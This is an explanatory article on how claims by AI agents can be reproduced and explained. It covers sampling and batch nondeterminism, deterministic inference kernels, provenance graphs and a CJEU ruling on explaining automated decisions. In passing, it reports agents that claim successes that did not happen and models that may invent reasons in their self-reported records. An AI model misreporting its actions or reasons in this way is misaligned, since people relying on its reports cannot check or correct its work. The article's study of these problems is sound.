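# Reproducing and interpreting the claims of AI agents

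## What does it mean to reproduce an agent's claim, and to interpret it?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search, run code and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, sort financial alerts and do research. Other people, and increasingly other agents, then have to decide whether to believe an agent's claims. Reproducing a claim means repeating the work behind it and checking whether the result is the same. Interpreting a claim means finding out why the agent reached it. Doing one does not guarantee the other. For example, an agent can give the same wrong answer every time without anyone knowing why.

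### How an agent works, and what it claims

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context, meaning the text or images it receives, to an output. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, and it carries out actions the model cannot, such as opening a file or placing an order. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), every harness has a loop, an interface to tools, some way of deciding what goes into the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on whether the model follows instructions.

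In each turn of the loop, the harness builds a prompt from its instructions, the task and whatever has happened so far. The model writes a response, which may include a request for a tool, such as a database query. The harness executes the query, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. One complete execution on one task is a run, and the step-by-step log of prompts, outputs, tool calls and results is its trace.

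The model and the harness therefore jointly produce whatever an agent asserts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, similarly explains that a test of "an agent" tests the two working together.

Take a constructed example. On 1 March a manufacturer's purchasing agent reads the news and the firm's order ledger. It gives a 70% chance that a supplier will deliver late, and it orders the parts from a second supplier. Its output could contain four kinds of claim:

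- a prediction: the 70% chance of late delivery;
- a decision with its grounds: to order elsewhere, because of that risk;
- a finding: for instance, that the supplier's deliveries in the ledger have been getting later;
- a report of action: that it has placed the new order.

These claims need different checks. Anyone with the ledger can test the finding. The prediction is harder to test, since a single delivery, late or on time, does not show whether 70% was the right number. The report of action is the easiest to check and probably the most dangerous to take on trust. De Macedo describes agents that hit an obstacle and report a success that did not happen. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Running the agent again would be a poor way to check, and it might book a second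 flight.

### Playback, re-execution and replication

People use "replay" and "reproduce" for at least three different operations on an agent's run.

Playback runs the harness again while feeding it the recorded responses of the model and tools. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entire request: the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. When the harness sends an identical request during playback, it gets the stored response and the model does not run. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) tested a system of this type on six recorded failures, with simulated model responses. Full playback made no model calls and gave bit-for-bit stable results over 20 repetitions.

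Successful playback shows that the record is complete enough to drive the harness, and that the harness does the same thing when it gets the same responses. A strict playback will fail at any step with a hidden dependence on the time of day, which is useful to engineers. Chawla and Koul also replay part of a run from the record and execute the rest live with new code, which shows whether a repair would have prevented the original failure. But playback of the 1 March run would return 70% every time, because that is the figure in the file. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes the guarantee as internal consistency under the recorded context, which does not imply that the outside world is still the same.

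Re-execution computes the model's outputs again in the same execution context, meaning everything other than the question that can change the answer: model version, serving software, prompts, tools, data, clock and memory. Success is good evidence that the stated model produces this output under the stated conditions, and that nobody made up or edited the record. It is also much harder to achieve, partly because small numerical differences in the computation can change the text and partly because providers change their models. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, does not promise exact replay for hosted models, on the ground that running a prompt again next month is a new experiment. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) concludes that auditors need to distinguish whether a system gives stable answers today from whether a past decision can be recovered. If the purchasing agent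 answers 40% on every attempt in April, its answers are stable, but the auditor still hasn't reproduced the 70% it gave on 1 March.

Replication tests the same claim with a new run, a different agent or new evidence, and the wording of the output need not match. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that study electricity grids, counts a result as reproducible when independent runs give statistically stable scores, even if the transcripts differ. Its case studies use ten runs each. A successful replication shows that the claim was not an accident of one run. If the second agent uses a different model and different sources, a quirk of the model or an error in one article is also less likely to have produced the claim. Replication is the only one of these operations that provides much evidence about whether the claim is true, but two agents can still agree because both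 read the same mistaken report.

All of this requires deciding what counts as "the same". *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. The study compared 2,957 recorded executions on two synthetic office tasks. In one task, an agent built on the now superseded model Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 cases of faulty data records, attempting each case three times. All three attempts ended in the same decision on 84% of cases, but they used the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

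The difference is sometimes harmless, as when two independent lookups swap order. It was not obviously harmless in one case, where the record contained a negative trade price. All three attempts ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. The reverse also happened in three cases on the other task, where a different model called the same tools in the same order and still changed its decision.

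Some of the 84% agreement may come from Khatchadourian's software rather than the model. When the software could not find a valid decision in the model's output, it filled in "quarantine" by default, and the records do not show where it did so. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* raises the related problem that an agent that gives the same answer in every case will look extremely reproducible.

### The older vocabulary of reproducibility

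Scientists disagreed about the meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate" long before AI agents existed. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) describes two nearly opposite usages. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, a job so mechanical that "a clerk can do it". The Association for Computing Machinery used "replicability" when a different team does this, and "reproducibility" when a team builds everything from scratch.

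Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, proposed giving each meaning of "reproducibility" its own label. In Plesser's summary, methods reproducibility means giving enough detail about procedures and data that someone could repeat them exactly. Results reproducibility means getting the same results from an independent study whose procedures match the original as closely as possible. Inferential reproducibility means drawing the same conclusions from either an independent replication or a reanalysis of the original study.

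Playback and re-execution test methods reproducibility, while replication with new evidence tests results reproducibility. A fresh run of the same agent on the same inputs fits neither category well, because the answer can differ even though the procedure is the same, which seldom happens in ordinary data analysis.

Inferential reproducibility is unusually easy to test on agents. Sense About Science USA's *What do we mean by “reproducibility”?* explains it as the question of whether two researchers who know exactly the same studies will come to the same beliefs. One can give a second model the same news and ledger as the first and see whether it also arrives near 70%.

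Goodman and colleagues also warned against using any of these terms as a surrogate for "truth". The terms don't cover an agent's reasons either. Suppose two agents both arrive at 70%, one because of a news report and the other because of the ledger. They agree by every definition above. If the newspaper retracts its report the next day, only one of them will change its forecast, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

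### Interpretation and its test

An interpretation here is an explanation of why an agent reached a conclusion, and it must be good enough to let someone predict what the agent would do if the inputs changed. Researchers call this property simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines it as how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations, and traces the idea to work from 2016 and 2017.

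*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turns the definition into a two-phase measurement. A predictor, which may be a person or another model, first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses the model's new answer. The predictor then reads the explanation and guesses again. The explanation's value is measured by how much it improves the accuracy of the guesses. The first phase is needed because the answers to many changed questions are easy to guess without an explanation.

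Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) illustrate the whole procedure with a small case in *Would this change your answer?*. They asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than its first argument, then adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, so the result is wrong even though it is reproducible by most standards.

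The proposed explanation was that the parameter names misled the model. If so, changing the names but not the arithmetic should remove the error. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also triggered it, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. Repeating the original prompt 30 times could not have shown that the names were the cause, because they were the same every time.

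Karvonen and colleagues treat such an explanation as a claim about behaviour only, not an account of the computation inside the model. They expect many of their explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they score methods against the measured results of the experiments rather than against those explanations. They also concede that anyone with access to the model could run the changed input instead of predicting the result. Prediction is still useful because nobody can run every possible change, and many people affected by a decision have no access to the model. An agent's own written reasoning is one possible interpretation, and it has to pass the same test as any other.

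### A court separates the two demands

European data protection law already distinguishes explaining a calculation from providing the means to repeat it. The leading authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). The case concerned a credit score, not a language model, but the same reasoning applies to the claims of AI agents.

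A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that the company had not provided it, and the court responsible for enforcing that finding asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company was also to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information. Together, these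 materials would be almost enough to re-execute the assessment.

The Court of Justice instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can understand which of her data went into the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The explanation must be intelligible because the law gives people a right to contest an automated decision, and they cannot use that right properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court added that the Austrian court could accept, as sufficiently clear, information on how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the test that Karvonen and colleagues apply to explanations of models.

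The explanation must also describe the calculation "actually applied". The information CK had received indicated very good credit standing, but the operator had turned her down as a bad risk. The Court held that if her real profile differed from that information, the company had to explain how that result came about. Somebody therefore still has to check that the explanation matches the computation that ran. The customer may not be able to do this, because a company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

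The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on individual people. An order for parts isn't one of these, so the people who question the purchasing agent have to decide for themselves what to ask.

### What a sceptic would ask about the supplier

A sceptical colleague at the manufacturer can open the ledger and the purchasing system. That colleague might ask:

- Does the order with the second supplier exist, and did the agent place it only once?
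- Which articles, and which version of the ledger, did the agent have in front of it on 1 March?
- If we run it again on the same material, does it come back near 70%, or anywhere from 40% to 90%?
- When it has said 70% before, how often was the delivery late?
- Which piece of evidence moved the number, and would it have ordered elsewhere without that piece?
- At what probability does it switch suppliers, and who chose that threshold?

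Now suppose that one of the manufacturer's customers has an agent of its own, which must decide whether to rely on the promised delivery date. It has no access to the colleague's systems and sees only what the manufacturer sends. Its questions start further back:

- Did a model produce this forecast at all, and was it the model that the manufacturer names?
- Does the record date from 1 March, or did someone write it after the delivery was due?
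- Is this the only run, or the one the manufacturer liked best out of ten?
- Can I have the articles and the ledger entries or, if the ledger is confidential, some proof of what it contained?
- What would I need in order to run the agent myself, and how close must my answer come to count as the same?
- Has anyone other than the agent, such as the second supplier, confirmed the order?
- If I propose a change to the inputs, will the manufacturer run it and let me check the result?

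A signed credential for the purchasing agent would answer few of these questions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the same model can give different outputs on the same input, so proving an agent's identity does not guarantee its behaviour. A model card, the usual public description of a model, does not help much either, because it carries no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. The colleague can answer several of the questions in an afternoon by opening the right database, but the customer's agent needs evidence that it can check from outside.

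## Why does the same agent give different answers to the same question?

Suppose the sceptical colleague runs the purchasing agent again on the same articles and ledger, and this time it gives a 55% chance of late delivery. Part of the difference may be by design, because the software around a language model usually picks words partly at random. Other possible causes are rounding errors in the arithmetic, changes the provider has made to the model, and tools that return new data.

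### Sampling and temperature

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores z into probabilities p with the softmax function, in which T is a setting called the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Only the temperature changes between the rows below.

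| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

To choose a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order if the draw is 0.5 and escalates the case if it is 0.7. The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm that gives the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. A run that uses sampling can therefore be re-executed, because the software picks the same tokens when the probabilities and the seed are the same. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only best-effort reproducibility, because the systems behind the service can change.

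As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 1. At temperature zero, software picks that token every time instead of drawing at random, so people who want repeatable answers often use this setting. It is not available for every model. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5.

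Setting the temperature to zero can also make an agent worse. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. With a simple harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at its usual temperature and at zero.

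Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents repeatable either. One of them, built on Qwen3-32B, ran through the full set ten times at that setting and solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems each time.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) illustrates the consequences with a three-digit format, in which adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4.

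Now add a second 23.4, rounding to three digits after each step:

- Starting with the large number, 1230 + 23.4 becomes 1250, and 1250 + 23.4 becomes 1270.
- Starting with the small numbers, 23.4 + 23.4 is exactly 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 becomes 1280.

Both answers follow the rules of the format. Three digits is also fairly realistic, since BF16, the 16-bit format many models run in, holds slightly fewer than three decimal digits. In a more extreme demonstration, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

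A model adds up thousands of products to compute a single token's score, or logit. Adding them in a different order changes the score slightly, which affects the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one such case. At the 280th token of an answer, the leading token's logit fell from 24.625 to 24.5, a competing token overtook it, and the rest of the answer changed.

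Near-ties are uncommon, but a long answer will probably contain some. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other in about 1% of 2.6 million token choices by three small models. A gap that small makes the first token at most about 10% more likely than the second. The paper also found that the share of choices that rounding noise can change shrinks in proportion to the noise. Arithmetic that is ten times as precise changes a tenth as many tokens, but only exact numerical agreement prevents every change.

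Rounding noise can also change the answer above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities varied between runs, and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much less near 0 or 1. Fixing the seed repeats the random draws, but when the probabilities change, so do the boundaries between tokens on the interval from 0 to 1, and the same draw can select a different token.

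### Batch size, not concurrency

Models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. Some GPU routines add up the cores' results in the order they arrive, which is unpredictable, but the computation that takes a model from its input to its next-token scores normally uses none of these routines. Horace He argues that the popular explanation for the variation, which attributes it to this unpredictable order, is therefore largely wrong for language models. When a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical down to the last bit.

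On He's account, the main cause is that the batch size changes. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together. The low-level GPU routines, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so they add the same numbers in a different order. The result is always the same for any given batch, but users can't see or control how many other people are sending requests, so the answer they get varies unpredictably. It is affected only by the number of other requests, not by their text. The same thing happens on other kinds of processor.

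He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. The server returned 80 distinct completions of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have split off later. With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

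This is strong evidence that batch size was the cause in that system, but answers can vary for other reasons. Qi and colleagues sent the same prompt repeatedly to an Nvidia H100 GPU with nothing else in the batch, and still got more than one answer. The variation disappeared when they switched off one attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library. They didn't establish what that routine was doing, so the popular explanation may be right in this case.

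### How batch-invariant kernels work

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same numerical result regardless of which other requests share its batch. On a single GPU, only three of a model's operations need special treatment to be batch-invariant, because only these add up long lists of numbers.

The simplest operation is RMSNorm, which rescales the list of numbers representing each token by dividing them by the square root of the mean of their squares. This requires adding up the squares. A kernel normally has each core add up one token's list alone, which works equally well for 200 lists or 2,000. When there are fewer lists than cores, a fast kernel splits each list among several cores so that none sits idle, which changes the order of addition. The batch-invariant version doesn't split the lists and leaves some cores idle.

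Matrix multiplication has the same problem on a larger scale. Every number in the output is a sum of products. The kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core. For small batches, fast libraries divide each sum among several cores, a technique called split-K, or switch to a different hardware instruction that adds in its own order. He's solution is to use one configuration for every size. In He's test, this was about 20% slower than Nvidia's own library.

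Attention is the hardest operation to make reproducible. It combines the current token with stored information about all the earlier ones, which the server keeps in a key-value cache. Because attention sums over the tokens in the text, the result also depends on how the server splits the text. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a 128-token text has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. Processing the two parts separately takes three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones, while processing all 128 together takes four blocks and adds the numbers in a different order. Writing the new tokens into the cache before attention starts makes the layout the same in both cases.

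One core would take too long to compute the whole sum for a long text, so the server splits the sum among several cores. The usual method chooses the number of pieces based on the server's load, so it might cut 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant method fixes the size of each piece instead. With a size of 256, it cuts the same text into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232, with the same boundaries regardless of the server's load.

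### What determinism costs, and two alternatives

He measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, running on one GPU. With its ordinary settings, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, generated 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, which is 62% longer than with the ordinary settings.

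LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, also from September 2025, reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, another open-source server, by 34% on average. In tests of 50 trials each, the mode reduced the number of distinct outputs from as many as 18 to one. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, which makes sampling above temperature zero repeatable. Even so, LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

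*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found He's matrix-multiplication kernel up to 63% slower than Nvidia's library, compared with the 20% that He reported, so the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the chip and the size of the matrices. The paper also showed that one request for deterministic output slows the whole batch. Eleven ordinary requests on SGLang together produced 931 tokens a second, but when one of them required deterministic output, all eleven had to use the slower kernels and the total fell to about 415.

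LLM-42 avoids this by letting the server generate text in the fast, slightly unpredictable way and then checking it:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with others, which makes the first token repeatable.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens at normal speed, in whatever batch is running.
3. It recomputes those tokens in a pass of fixed size. Because the size never changes, neither does the order of addition.
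4. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens to the user. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that point, discards the rest and carries on from there.

The server also replaces the cached values with those from the checking pass, because noise in the cache could change a later token even when all the current tokens match.

The method is practical because mismatches are rare. More than half of the requests in one test needed no correction. A longer checking window is more efficient per token but wastes more work when a mismatch occurs. Recomputation added about 7% with windows of 32 tokens and 46% with windows of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short windows from several requests together. In the eleven-request test, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, close to the ordinary speed. When every request had to be deterministic,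 it outperformed SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads.

BlockLock, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps the shape of the batch constant without changing the kernels. In its main version, every batch has the same number of rows, each padded to the same width, and the protected request always sits in the same row. Neighbouring requests can vary in content and length, but the kernels receive the same shape each time and so add numbers in the same order. The method relies on position invariance, a weaker property than batch invariance. *CoRun* (2026), an earlier padding method, uses this term to mean that, at a fixed batch size, moving a request or changing its neighbours doesn't affect its result.

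In Qi and colleagues' comparisons, pairs of runs produced the same text 53% of the time with ordinary batching and every time with BlockLock. On average over short tasks, BlockLock added 0.5–0.8% to the running time in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and 5.4–6.9% in vLLM. The padding can add far more time than that. One group of requests with uneven lengths took 43.5% longer with the PyTorch version.

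The methods differ in speed and in what someone needs to re-execute an old request. BlockLock's guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size and row width, so that person has to know both. Batch-invariant kernels don't require this because they give the same result at any batch size. LLM-42 needs the same fixed checking pass as the original run, but not the same traffic. All three methods need the original kind of chip.

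### What still differs between machines and software versions

Cooper and colleagues ran three models at temperature zero on three types of Nvidia GPU, with identical software and settings. Depending on the model and the test, the answer text differed between at least two of the GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. Nvidia's libraries use different kernels for each type of GPU. The GPUs' specialised matrix units also round in ways that Nvidia doesn't document and that vary between generations.

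Their own kernels, called ReproFuse, use standard arithmetic alone and add numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the problem. With these kernels, the models produced identical text on all three GPU types in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, the text differed on one test problem because of an exact tie at one token. ReproFuse covers matrix multiplication but not attention, which caused the mismatch.

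The study also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. One model's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight compared different prompts. Because of this alone, up to 37.6% of results appeared to differ between GPUs. Someone who checked only the questions and answers would have attributed these differences to the hardware.

Software that advertises determinism does not deliver it for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a strict definition of determinism, under which every execution with the same model, configuration, prompt and random seed must give bit-for-bit identical logits at each position in the output. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and how it used the cache. vLLM passed every comparison on Llama3.1-8B, but both programs failed some comparisons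 of every kind on Gemma3-4B. A mismatch in logits does not necessarily change the text. Gemma 3 is also not among the models listed as tested in *Batch Invariance*, vLLM's documentation page for the feature, which still describes it as a beta version.

Qin and colleagues also built a server with a machine-checked proof that it meets their definition, and the server passed all 5,488 comparisons. They point out that the definition doesn't require the output to be correct.

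### How one token changes the rest of the run

A changed token in an agent's output can change a tool call, and the result of that call becomes part of the model's next input, whereas in a chatbot a changed token often changes only the phrasing. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero in which the task was to add a feature to the Paginator class in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

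The first run went on to search a single file, put its new code in the wrong place, and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task. This is one case, chosen as an illustration, but early splits were typical. For DeepSWE-preview, two runs usually split around the 5th token at temperature 1, and they still usually split at temperature zero, around the 56th token.

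A changed token doesn't always change the agent's action. Qi and colleagues sent a model 188 requests that called for it to use a tool, and changing the shape of the batch altered the tool call in two of them. Roughly 99% of the calls stayed the same, but a difference becomes more likely when an agent makes many calls in a row. Suppose that at each of 50 steps an agent has a 99% chance of doing the same as in the first run, provided that it has matched so far. The chance that the whole run matches is 0.99^50, or about 61%. For a 95% chance that all 50 steps match, the agent would need about a 99.9% chance of matching at each step.

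The same calculation applies to the tokens inside one answer. If each token has a probability p of changing, the probability that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is 0.001 and the answer has 1,000 tokens, that probability is 63%. Cooper and colleagues used this formula to predict how often answers would differ between GPUs, and the predicted rates were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

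The 61% is only an illustration, and real agents don't spread their differences evenly over a run. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested clinical agents over repeated runs, and in three of four test conditions the median first difference came at the first action. The agents sometimes placed different medical orders for the same patient, and did so more often at higher temperatures. But runs that take different steps can still reach the same decision, as they often did in Khatchadourian's tests. The chance that a run matches step by step is therefore a poor guide to how stable its conclusion is, and measuring that stability takes repeated runs.

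### Model updates and live tools

An agent's answers can also differ because its model or tools have changed, as they often do. A provider can update a model, or the systems that serve it, while the service looks the same to users. Someone who sends the same prompt a month later may then be comparing two different models without knowing it, and neither fixing the seed nor setting the temperature to zero will prevent this.

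A more ordinary cause is that the agent's tools can return different results from one run to the next. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed can't stop a webpage or database entry from changing, or a connection from timing out. Researchers who want to measure the model's own variation therefore remove this cause first. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input.

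The purchasing agent may see different evidence if the colleague lets it read the news again. By April the newspaper may have corrected its article about the supplier, and the ledger will contain another month of deliveries. A drop from 70% to 55% might then be a sensible response to better evidence, or it might result from a near-tie between two tokens or a new version of the model. The colleague can tell which explanation is right only if someone kept the article, the ledger and the name of the exact model version from 1 March.

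## What has to be recorded for someone else to reconstruct a run?

A provenance record is a structured account of the inputs, actions and actors that produced an output. It shows which model call read which document, and which later steps relied on the answer. A folder containing only the article, the ledger and the name of the model version would lack these links. The customer's agent also needs some reason to believe that the manufacturer hasn't edited the record or omitted anything from it.

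### Entities, activities and agents

PROV is a general vocabulary for provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, adopted in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define its three basic types:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. People, companies and ordinary software all count, so the word is much broader here than in "AI agent".

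Seven core relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity *used* an entity, and an entity *was generated by* an activity. One entity *was derived from* another. One activity *was informed by* another if it used an entity the other generated. The remaining three relations assign responsibility: an entity *was attributed to* an agent, an activity *was associated with* an agent, and one agent *acted on behalf of* another.

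Moreau and Missier treat a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge as two entities because their "fixed aspects" differ. The ledger on 1 March and the ledger in April are likewise two entities, so a record that points only to "the ledger" does not identify which one the agent read.

PROV has no terms for a prompt or a model's response. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. Each call to a model is an activity that uses a prompt and a description of the model, including its name, provider and temperature, and generates a response. Each use of a tool is also an activity, linked to the model calls that informed it. The agent's decision is an entity, so the record can show which later steps used it.

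The extension is meant for agents' workflows in general, and Souza and colleagues illustrate it with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer, a routine scores them, and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so one error could spoil the rest of the print. An engineer who finds a bad decision at layer 2 can follow the graph back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, and forward to the layers it affected. In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues demonstrate five such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but they don't measure how often the queries lead to the real cause of an error.

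### The purchasing run as a graph

Suppose the purchasing agent's run consisted of six activities:

1. A model call used the newspaper article and generated the finding that the supplier's workers were on strike.
2. Another model call used a trade bulletin and generated the same finding.
3. Another used the ledger as of 1 March and generated the finding that deliveries had been getting later.
4. The forecasting call used the strike finding and the ledger finding, and generated the 70% forecast.
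5. The decision step used the forecast and the firm's threshold, and generated the decision to order elsewhere.
6. A tool call used the decision and generated the order with the second supplier.

All six were associated with the purchasing agent, which acted on behalf of the manufacturer.

If the newspaper withdraws its article, the effect depends on how the trade bulletin learned of the strike. If it learned independently, the strike finding still has a source, and so does everything that depends on it. If it copied the newspaper, the graph needs a link from the bulletin back to the article, and the strike finding loses its support. The 70% forecast then loses its support too, and the decision loses its stated grounds. The ledger finding is unaffected, and so is the report that the agent placed an order, because the agent did place it, even though the evidence behind it has been withdrawn.

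The agent may have had no way of knowing that the bulletin copied the newspaper. The graph would then lack the link between them and show two sources where there was only one.

In *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020) automated this kind of reasoning before language-model agents existed. They combined PROV with truth maintenance, an older technique that stores, for every conclusion, each set of inputs that would be enough to support it. When a user withdraws an input, a conclusion loses its support only if all of its sets contained that input.

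Their fictional example was the conclusion that a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, had been in the United States. The evidence came from the ship's own transponder, a shipping news service and a Twitter post. The conclusion still held after everything the ship reported about itself was withdrawn, because the two text sources supported it. The evidence from both depended on software that picks out names in text, so withdrawing that software's output as well left the conclusion without support. A user can therefore withdraw a method as easily as a source.

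"Falls" here means only that the record no longer fully supports the conclusion. The model might still have answered 70% from the ledger alone. Moreau and Missier warn that an activity can use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first, as when a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas. Model calls are difficult because everything in the prompt counts as used. The graph shows that the strike finding was in the prompt, but someone has to rerun the forecast without it to learn whether it affected the number.

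PROV also cannot directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, proposes adding both relations and notes that they depend on comparing the content of the evidence and the claim. The person or model making that comparison may get it wrong. Friedman and colleagues say that their graphs are "not necessarily explanations".

### Recording the agent's reasons

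Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a format with separate fields for reasons, the Agent Execution Record. Their running example is an agent that investigates why customers can't connect to a database. At every step the agent fills in three fields:

- intent: why it chose this action;
- observation: what it concluded from the result;
- inference: how that conclusion changes what it will do next.

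At the second step, the agent intends to find out which machine is failing, so it checks each one for a listener, the program that accepts connections. The tool's output shows that the third machine has no listener. The agent observes that this explains the failed connections and infers that something else must have stopped the listener. Its new plan is to examine the third machine, which turns out to have run out of memory.

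The record also stores each version of the plan, with a pointer to the step that prompted the change. It stores the final verdict with its confidence score, the steps it relied on and the alternatives the agent rejected. An opening file identifies the model, the prompt version and the authority under which the agent acted. This file also lists the passages of documentation that entered the model's context, which is more useful than a list of everything the agent could have looked up.

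Most logging systems save the messages and tool results, but Vispute and Kadam argue that this isn't enough because identical states can hide different intents. For example, an agent might check the listener in one run because it plans to go through the system layer by layer, and in another because the error message contained "TNS", which suggests a network fault. The call and the saved state are the same in both runs. An analyst could search the model's messages for a reason, but the model may not have given one, may have made one up afterwards, or may word it differently in every run.

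The argument is convincing about wording, because fixed fields let a company count how often its agent changed plan after the first step across a thousand investigations. It is weaker about invented reasons, since the same model fills in the intent field and can invent a reason there too. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this and compare the fields to a doctor's case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful. A record format can't establish whether such self-reports are faithful.

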